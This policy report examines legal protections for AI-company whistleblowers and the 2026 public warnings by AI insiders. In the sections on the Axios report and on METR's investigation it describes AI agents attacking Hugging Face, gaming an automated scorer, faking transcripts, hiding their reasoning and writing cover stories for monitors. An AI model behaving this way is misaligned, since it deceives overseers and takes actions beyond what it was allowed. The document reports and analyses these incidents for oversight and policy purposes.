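Two laws on financial fraud give some AI employees partial protection. Congress passed the first, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, a violation of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. They may report to a supervisor, a federal agency, or any member or committee of Congress. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover the job, lost pay and legal costs, and an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute cannot keep the case out of court.

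The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and lets employees sue without first going to the Labor Department. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. It therefore doesn't protect an employee who goes only to a senator, though it may protect someone who goes to the SEC first and later reports to Congress.

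According to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it, and to subsidiaries included in their accounts. Google DeepMind's American employees are therefore covered through Alphabet, Google's listed parent, but employees of private AI companies generally are not. A Labor Department digest, *SOX Digest Covered Respondent*, describes a case in which a judge rejected a worker's argument that a company was covered because it had to file reports about its retirement plan. Dodd-Frank is not limited to public companies, since private companies can defraud investors too.

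Sarbanes-Oxley applies to a company preparing to sell shares to the public only if its registration statement has taken effect by the relevant time, according to The Employment Law Group, a law firm. Anthropic amended its registration statement, a document called an S-1, in November 2026. Until the statement takes effect, Sarbanes-Oxley probably does not protect an Anthropic employee who warns a senator, even about a false claim in the filing. Dodd-Frank should protect an employee who reports the same false claim to the SEC, because lying to prospective investors can be illegal before any shares are sold.

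Under either law, the employee has to present a safety concern as a claim about investors, as Frances Haugen's lawyers did. It may be enough to believe that the company lied to investors about a model's danger, but not merely that the model is dangerous.

### Three measures written for or applied to AI

Three newer measures deal with AI more directly: a bill in Congress, a California law, and a general European whistleblower law that now covers violations of the European Union's AI Act.

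| | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a violation through work, including contractors, job applicants and former employees |
| What qualifies | Violations of federal law, poor responses to serious dangers, and security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53's safety rules | Violations of the AI Act, including attempts to evade its purpose |
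| Who may receive the report | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Managers, California's attorney general and federal authorities | The company, national authorities and EU bodies; the public in limited cases |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Fast court orders and legal fees, on top of other state remedies | Reinstatement and back pay; some countries add damages |
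| Waivers and arbitration | Contracts cannot waive the protections or require arbitration first | Companies may not make contracts that prevent protected reports; no rule on arbitration | Contracts, including arbitration agreements, cannot waive the protections |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not enacted | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force for AI Act violations since August 2, 2026 |

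### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill applies to almost any employer and defines AI very broadly, so it would cover far more than the frontier AI companies. It would protect people who give information to any member or committee of Congress, as well as those who testify in or assist a congressional investigation. That should cover much of the private contact before a hearing, when an insider currently has the least protection.

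The clause on security flaws fits William Saunders's claim that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. An employee reporting such a flaw would not have to identify a broken law or show that anyone had stolen anything.

The clause on dangers is harder to apply. It covers a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) urges Congress to delete the words about responding, which it says appear in no other federal whistleblower law. It warns that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic, and that employees would have to establish both the danger and the poor response. The second point is somewhat overstated, because the bill requires only a reasonable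 belief. But until courts had ruled on the phrase, a lawyer could not confidently tell a client what counted as an appropriate response.

An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the report. The bill gives employees years to sue, but it takes its complaint procedure from the aviation whistleblower law, which has a 90-day filing limit. An employee who missed that limit might also lose the right to sue.

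The bill also does not mention equity. Double back pay may not adequately compensate an engineer who has lost as much equity as Daniel Kokotajlo risked. A court might count the shares as damages, but Sayidali and colleagues would rather add a sentence to the bill making it illegal to take back equity in retaliation.

They also want companies to be penalized just for writing gag clauses, as the SEC does under Rule 21F-17. The bill would stop a contract from taking away an employee's rights, but the employee might not know that. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that broad NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable.

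The bill went to the Senate's health and labor committee, not to the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to the labor committee's chair in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. PolicySoup's tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it in committee in July 2026. By then, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own version of the protections. None of these appears to have become law by early December 2026.

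### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a threshold that only very large training runs exceed. The whistleblower section of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone. It does not cover contractors or most ordinary engineers. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had reduced the number of people who qualified.

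The danger must also involve a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so an employee who had predicted it might not have qualified on this ground.

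Sayidali and colleagues criticize this threshold with good reason, but they do not mention that SB 53 also protects reports of violations of its safety rules, which need not involve a catastrophe. Those rules require a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. They also forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A broken safety promise can now be a violation that an employee may report.

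SB 53 is stricter than the federal bill on contracts because it forbids a company even to enter into a contract that prevents a protected report. It does not mention arbitration, and federal law generally stops states from banning arbitration agreements. A judge can quickly order a company to stop retaliating if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to violations of the safety rules, not to retaliation.

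The larger companies must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They have to send the employee monthly updates and show the reports to directors every quarter, leaving out any director the employee has accused. Such a system would have helped Ed Pierson, who wrote to every member of Boeing's board and heard nothing. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is critical overall but praises the internal channel and the requirement to tell employees about their rights.

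No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first 11 months. That is weak evidence about how many people have used the law, because it exempts employees' reports from public records requests and some disputes may go to private arbitration. The attorney general must give the legislature anonymized information about the reports every year, starting in January 2027.

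In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had recently objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused the executive of discriminating against a male employee, which the executive denied. Concerns about child safety would seldom involve the kinds of catastrophe that SB 53 describes, so the executive would probably have needed to suspect a violation of the safety rules to use the law's protections.

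### The European rules

The European Union adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019, and each member country had to write it into national law. It covers far more people than either American measure, including shareholders, volunteers and suppliers. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. The directive has explicitly covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

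The Directive protects reports of violations, so it does not cover reports of dangers that break no EU law. But the AI Act regulates much that U.S. federal law does not. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft, so an employee could report inadequate cybersecurity as a violation. Koivula and Koch caution that it is unclear whether protection extends to risks from models a company uses only internally.

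Employees may report to an outside authority without telling the company first. They may go public if the authorities fail to act within about three months, or sooner if the employees reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. They may reveal a trade secret if that is necessary to expose a violation. If an employee suffers harm after making a report, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason.

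The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, runs its own reporting tool. The office promises to say within 14 working days whether it can handle a case, and normally to report on its actions within three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. A tip may also lead the office to obtain the kind of documents that AI insiders have rarely been able to bring to Congress. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since August the office has been able to demand records and access to models. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

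But few of the people who build frontier models can rely on the Directive. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises AI insiders, points out that the Directive protects people from retaliation only if EU law governs their working relationship. An engineer with a California contract can send the AI Office a tip but can't use the Directive to fight a dismissal. Google DeepMind's London staff normally aren't covered either, because Britain has left the EU. Some EU countries have also written the Directive into national law badly.

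### A misreported safety test

Suppose a researcher at a private AI company in San Francisco tests whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The model gives dangerous help in three of 20 trials. Managers throw out those three trials as faulty, and the company announces that the model passed. The researcher thinks the trials were valid and wants to tell a Senate committee, but knows of no law the company has broken.

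The federal bill would offer the clearest protection because it names Congress as a recipient. The researcher would need to reasonably believe that discarding the results was not an appropriate response to a substantial and specific danger. Three successful trials might support that belief. The company would answer that it had reviewed the trials and found a technical error, and discarding the results for that reason might well be appropriate. If the test had instead measured the model's skill at chess, the researcher would have no such danger to report.

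The researcher may have found a violation of SB 53 without knowing it, because the company's announcement may have been a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The researcher is probably covered, since assessing that risk is part of the job. Managers who honestly and reasonably thought the trials were faulty would not have broken the law, but for protection the researcher needs only reasonable cause to believe they did. SB 53 lists the state attorney general and "a federal authority" as recipients but does not specify whether a congressional committee counts, so disclosures to Congress may not be protected.

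A colleague in marketing who saw the same results would not be a covered employee, but California's general whistleblower law would protect that colleague for reporting a suspected violation of SB 53 to a government agency.

The European rules would not protect the San Francisco researcher from being fired. If the same person worked in Paris under a French contract, they could report the matter to French authorities or the AI Office as a suspected failure to assess the model's risks properly. They would be less safe talking privately to Senate staff, because a foreign legislature is not one of the Directive's official channels.

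As the law stood in early December 2026, the San Francisco researcher could therefore go to California's attorney general with reasonable confidence, but would take a much greater risk by going to the Senate.

### Vague standards, leaks and duplication

Grassley argues that restrictive agreements discourage AI employees from approaching the government, including Congress, which needs their help to keep up with the industry. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill to SB 53 because it protects more people and a wider range of reports while respecting employers' legitimate interests.

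Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades in cases about government employees, which helps answer the objection that the phrase is too vague for a technology whose risks are so disputed. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Under that test, a report of a failed weapons trial would be much easier to defend than a forecast like the one Saunders gave senators. Some sincere warnings would go unprotected, but employees also couldn't claim protection for every pessimistic prediction.

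Companies also worry that protected reports will leak their secrets. The federal bill and SB 53 limit this risk by protecting reports to managers and government, but not to the press or private safety groups. So it is unclear whether either would have helped the three researchers OpenAI fired over alleged leaks to a safety group. The federal bill still lets an employee report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and some offices will guard a secret better than others. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public warnings when other reports have failed or the danger is imminent, as European law does. That would help employees whose warnings officials ignore, but it would rely more on one person's judgment about what is safe to publish.

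Neither American measure reliably covers outside evaluators such as METR, which often test models without being paid by the developer. A company could end their access after an unwelcome finding. Sarbanes-Oxley originally had a similar gap. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, according to Gitau and colleagues. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover employees of these subsidiaries.

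The new measures overlap with existing ones. Sarbanes-Oxley already protects employees who report that a listed AI company has lied to investors, and California's general whistleblower law already protects employees there who report illegal conduct. The overlap is smallest for reports of dangers that break no law and for reports to Congress, so the federal bill would add the most there. It would add less for violations of state rules, because its protection for reporting violations covers only federal law. Someone who reported a breach of SB 53 to a senator would also have to show a serious danger or a security flaw to be protected by the bill.

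### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Some members of Congress want a single national standard in place of state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. The idea returned that fall, and in December whistleblower groups warned in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that overriding state laws would remove safety standards and protections for AI whistleblowers. Later that month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 took effect as planned.

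In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to keep strong state laws in place. The coalition said whistleblower protections deserved attention but left them off its list of minimum requirements. Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two other AI safety bills quickly that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

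The effect on employees would depend on the wording of the federal law, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the safety rules but left California's general whistleblower law in place, employees could still report violations of the law, but misleading the public about a catastrophic risk might no longer be a violation.

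## Public warnings by AI insiders in 2026 and how they could be checked

The AI insiders who attracted the most attention in 2026 went to the public, not to a senator or regulator, so whistleblower laws offered them little protection. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and David Robinson left OpenAI in October. In November, Axios reported the fears of more than two dozen unnamed people who knew about debates inside the two companies. None of them appears to have released an internal document. Much of what they said was opinion or prediction, but each warning included factual claims that company records could confirm or disprove.

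### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon, then 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He announced his resignation on X on September 8. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

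That accusation was a judgment, and his warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade was a forecast. His factual claims were narrower. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that people building AI sincerely believed in this danger, and that many executives and senior researchers tried to sound sensible to the press but expressed fear in private.

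Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Few AI insiders have had public support from a named employee still at the company. Hubinger's reply confirmed that senior people hold such beliefs, but it could not show that they were right. He was also talking about a longer period than Coxon was.

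Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon feared pressure to race would eventually make a company "skip steps in the oversight process", but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular safety rule. He had been there for only four months and left two months before any of his equity vested. He still had equity in OpenAI, so his criticism of that company went against his own financial interest. This is a good reason to think he was sincere, but it does not show that his forecast was right.

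Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension."

### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). These reports describe how the company tested a product and what risks remain. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in *The Atlantic* on October 3.

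He argued that OpenAI relied on trial and error, releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which he said were growing as AI became more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

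The facts behind this argument are mostly undisputed. OpenAI calls its method "iterative deployment" and has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Robinson's conclusion that the company was not careful enough is a judgment, but his job put him in a good position to make it. The 12 reports are public. Their drafts and reviewers' comments on them could show whether launch dates cut testing short.

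OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure that models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The decision is evidence against Robinson's picture of a company sprinting from launch to launch. But it provides little evidence about how carefully OpenAI handles models during training and internal use, which matters because the Hugging Face attack began with a model that OpenAI had not released.

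### The Axios report on unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would choose profits over safety.

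The report's sources made three factual claims that matter more than these opinions. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

The companies' own publications partly support the first claim. In August, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also said that it routinely trains experimental models it never intends to release, so the existence of a stronger unreleased model is not evidence that the company considers it too dangerous to sell.

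The number of sources is good evidence that employees were having these debates, but weaker evidence about the tests, because ten people may have heard about the same result from one colleague. Mills did not cite test logs, and readers cannot tell how many of the sources, some of whom were outside the companies, had worked on the tests.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own detriment. It had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company denied in its statement that the models had been hard to control.

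### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Coxon had called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, went further in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

An employee who leaves an AI company loses some influence over it and nearly all access to its internal information. Daniel Kokotajlo had to testify about the Hugging Face attack as an outsider. Tomek Korbak was still at OpenAI and, by his own account, helped METR investigate the attack. If everyone who worries about safety resigns, fewer people will be left to notice problems, object to launches or know which files investigators should request.

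However, employees may have less influence than they feel they have. Some who spoke to Mills thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. People who stay also help to build the systems they fear. Coxon said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would otherwise build them first, and that reasoning can justify staying almost indefinitely.

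The most useful insider for Congress may be one who stays long enough to learn where the evidence is and leaves before it is out of date. Hubinger showed that a current employee can also speak bluntly, but he was a senior figure at a company that already discusses these risks in public. A junior engineer could not count on an employer being as tolerant.

### Documents from lawsuits, incident reports and securities filings

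Leaked documents can corroborate a warning quickly, as Frances Haugen's did, but an AI employee who copies them takes a serious legal risk. A lawsuit can bring out similar documents without a leak. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant evidence, lawyers can demand internal records and question witnesses under oath.

In a deposition for Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors before they fired Sam Altman in 2023. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The outside investigation that OpenAI commissioned after the firing never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew, so the public learned much from the deposition that it had not learned from the investigation.

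Musk's lawyers also exposed weaknesses in the memo. Most of its evidence had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of her claims with the people involved. He said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. Senators questioning a friendly witness for five minutes each probably would not have gotten that admission.

The exhibits included private journal entries by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2017 he worried that a promise to remain a nonprofit would be "a lie" if the company changed its structure a few months later. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted him selectively. The entries concern corporate structure, not safety, but similar evidence could test Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than they admit. But discovery covers only what is relevant to the suit, and the evidence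 can come late. Sutskever testified about his memo two years after he wrote it.

Companies also publish their own accounts of failures. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack attributed it mainly to a research prototype that the company had never meant to release. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI had mostly confirmed what was already known and had reflected little on its safety culture.

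Anthropic's August risk report was in some ways more damaging to the company than Coxon's resignation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company disclosed that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behavior during a production run, and that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had once run without monitoring. Critics could quote these admissions without trusting an insider. But a company decides which lapses to include, and readers cannot see what it left out.

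A securities filing has more legal force, because misleading investors can be illegal. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Mills reported that Anthropic has since gone public, so it will have to file regular reports and its employees should now be protected by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But companies write filings to inform investors, and they may leave out a dangerous test result that lawyers think would not affect the share price.

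### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

METR has seen more of the inner workings of OpenAI and Anthropic than almost any other outsider. In August 2026, two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first planned for two days but invited them back twice. METR took no payment for the work, according to its opening statement, republished in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

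The investigators concluded that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the cybersecurity test within four hours, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked so that it would accept the cheats.

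The investigation also showed that an AI company's product can tamper with the evidence, a problem that tobacco and aviation investigators never had. Agents had faked 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined. They were usually trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but an investigator who trusted those records would have misunderstood what happened.

METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI placed larger restrictions on the investigation itself, limiting it to July 7 to 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also could not run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They relied heavily on other OpenAI models to read the transcripts, and found that these models sometimes understated the agents'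 deception.

The investigation is therefore strong evidence about one week but only weak evidence about whether OpenAI has a wider problem. It supports Robinson's claim that serious failures occur and the Axios sources' claim that some internal models are hard to control, but it cannot show how common either problem is. The Decoder reported that, shortly after the attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

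### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR compare the company's public statements with information it withholds. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment.

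METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It thought the company's evidence was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

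This fits both sides of the argument after Coxon resigned. The models of July 2026 could pose a low risk even if Hubinger's estimate for the next decade is right, and safety that depends on limited capabilities will weaken as models improve.

On November 5, METR published a second review, about how quickly Anthropic was advancing. Using internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

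That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgment. METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had based its finding that it met the threshold on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Ordinary investors could not judge whether METR or Anthropic had read the data correctly. A Senate committee could have asked to see the redacted evidence in closed session.

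METR's access also depends on the companies' consent. Nobody has shown that this softened its conclusions, and its criticism of Anthropic suggests it did not, but a company could refuse METR's next request. Reviewers without inside access are freer to criticize but see much less. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C in its summer 2026 safety index, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The index graded policies and disclosures and did not certify any model as safe or unsafe.

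### How records could test a forecast

When Victor DeNoble told Congress that Philip Morris had suppressed his nicotine study, members already had a copy of the study. Coxon's forecast that AI will kill people in 2030 can't be checked the same way, because no memo can prove it, and even an honest company might have files full of disagreement about it.

Concealment is also harder to prove against AI companies, because their leaders often describe the danger themselves. The tobacco companies publicly denied what their own scientists had told them. Hubinger says openly on X that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence, so nobody can accuse him of hiding it. The companies may be hiding more specific facts, such as how often their monitoring fails or managers overrule a safety team.

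An investigator can therefore break a forecast into assumptions about what is happening now, and ask for records on each:

| Claim | Records that could test it |
|---|---|
| Executives are more frightened in private than in public | Board papers, internal messages and staff surveys on risk |
| Launch schedules leave too little time for care | Test timetables, drafts of safety reports and reviewers' objections |
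| The most advanced models escape control in tests | Complete logs of all tests, with copies that the models cannot alter |
| Models hide their reasoning from monitors | Comparisons between what models wrote and what they did, including cases the monitors missed |
| Competition will make companies skip oversight | Every approved exception to the safety policy, with its date and reason |

The last row is the most relevant to Coxon's fear. His forecast would look much stronger if Anthropic had granted two exceptions in 2025 and 20 in 2026, most of them to meet a launch date, and weaker if the number had fallen while competition grew. Neither result would establish the chance of extinction, but Congress does not need to know that chance to decide whether a company is skipping safety checks.

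In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported that the team received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. A committee could check this report against the company's computing logs without having to decide whether superintelligence was coming.

### The response in Congress

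In February 2026, after an earlier round of insider warnings, Axios's *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) said that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress." By the end of September, senators had called for AI rules and held the hearing on rogue agents.

The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face attack, because both the hearing and Richard Blumenthal's letter to OpenAI focused on AI agents. Neither Coxon nor Robinson appears to have testified to Congress by early December. No committee appears to have publicly demanded the test logs that could settle the claims in the Axios report, or the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November review.

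## What separated the cases that led to law or enforcement

In the tobacco, Boeing and Facebook cases, a law or a large enforcement action followed the insiders' testimony, though Congress took 15 years to regulate cigarettes. Peiter Zatko's testimony about Twitter and the 2024 testimony about AI companies have apparently led to neither. The cases differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell which differences mattered.

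| | Tobacco, 1994 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Instagram and teenagers, 2021 and 2023 | Twitter's security, 2022 | AI companies, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already visible | Widespread disease, but no single disaster | Two crashes, 346 deaths | Individual tragedies, with the cause disputed | Hacked accounts and misused phone numbers | None on the scale the witnesses feared |
| Documents | A suppressed study, leaked papers, then millions of pages from lawsuits | About 600,000 pages of records, plus Ed Pierson's emails | Thousands of pages of internal research, then records from lawsuits | A long disclosure with exhibits | No internal company documents |
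| Past conduct or future risk | Past | Past | Past and continuing | Past and continuing | Mostly future |
| Regulator with existing powers | None until 2009 | FAA | Consumer protection agencies, but no safety regulator | FTC, which already had an order against Twitter | No federal safety regulator |
| Lawsuits able to use the evidence | State suits and the racketeering case | Federal prosecution and families' suits | Suits by states, school districts and users | Elon Musk's attempt to escape buying Twitter | None known over the conduct described |
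| Sustained committee support | Until the 1994 election | Yes | In the Senate | One main hearing | Two senators, who introduced a bill a year later |
| Outcome | 1998 settlement, 2006 court ruling, 2009 law | 2020 law, 2021 agreement with prosecutors | 2026 settlement with 47 states | None apparent | None traceable to the hearing |
| Years from testimony to outcome | About 4½, 12 and 15 | About 1 | Almost 5 from Frances Haugen, almost 3 from Arturo Béjar | More than 4 without one | More than 2 without one |

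The last row measures the time from testimony to law or enforcement, but not the testimony's effect. For example, the House had already been investigating Boeing for nine months when Pierson testified. The table leaves out Sarah Wynn-Williams and the Meta researchers, who testified in 2025, because laws and lawsuits often take longer than the time that has passed since then.

Two conditions come closest to separating the cases that led to law or enforcement from those that didn't. In the tobacco, Boeing and Instagram cases, people had already died or said the product had hurt them, and state or federal lawyers could bring a case over that harm. It was much harder to name anyone seriously injured by the flaws Zatko described, and the AI witnesses mostly feared harm to future victims.

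Five cases are too few to establish a rule, though. Several other explanations fit most of them, but each explanation fits at least one case poorly.

### Disasters and the speed of lawmaking

Perhaps disasters prompt Congress to act, and testimony only influences what it then does. The Boeing case fits this view very well. The inquiry began only after two crashes, and insiders contributed most clearly to particular provisions of the law. Nobody died in the 2024 door-plug accident, and no comparable overhaul of aircraft certification followed Sam Salehpour's testimony, although Congress also had less left to fix by then.

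Many other safety rules followed disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the United States began requiring approval of new drugs after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, and tightened aviation standards after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. As an exception, it cites the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which aviation executives themselves championed because they thought their industry could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

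The kind of disaster matters too. The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The highly visible damage from the Exxon Valdez spill ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill cleanups. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, whose effects were much harder to see, had less concrete results.

Lists of disasters that led to laws leave out the disasters that did not. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, avoided this problem by following 85 countries over eight years. Governments rated their own progress on 22 activities meant to reduce disaster risk, using a five-point scale. Countries that had suffered more frequent or severe floods, storms and other natural hazards than usual generally did not improve more, and the weak relationship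 that did appear was slightly negative. Governments may have rated themselves generously, and the result may not apply to a plane crash, where lawmakers can blame a company. The study is still good evidence that disasters do not reliably produce reform.

Research on American politicians suggests that disasters mainly influence those who were already sympathetic. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* (2019) used federal disaster declarations from 1989 to 2014 and found that members of Congress were more likely to support environmental regulation the year after a hurricane hit their district. Most of the change came from experienced members, those in safe seats and those with strong environmental records. They also did worse in the next elections, so other members had little reason to copy them.

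A shocking event can also help people who want the opposite policy. The Conversation's *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting* describes a study of more than 20,000 state gun bills. State legislatures considered 15 percent more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting, but some of the laws they passed loosened restrictions. An AI disaster might likewise help whoever had a bill ready, including people who wanted to override state safety laws.

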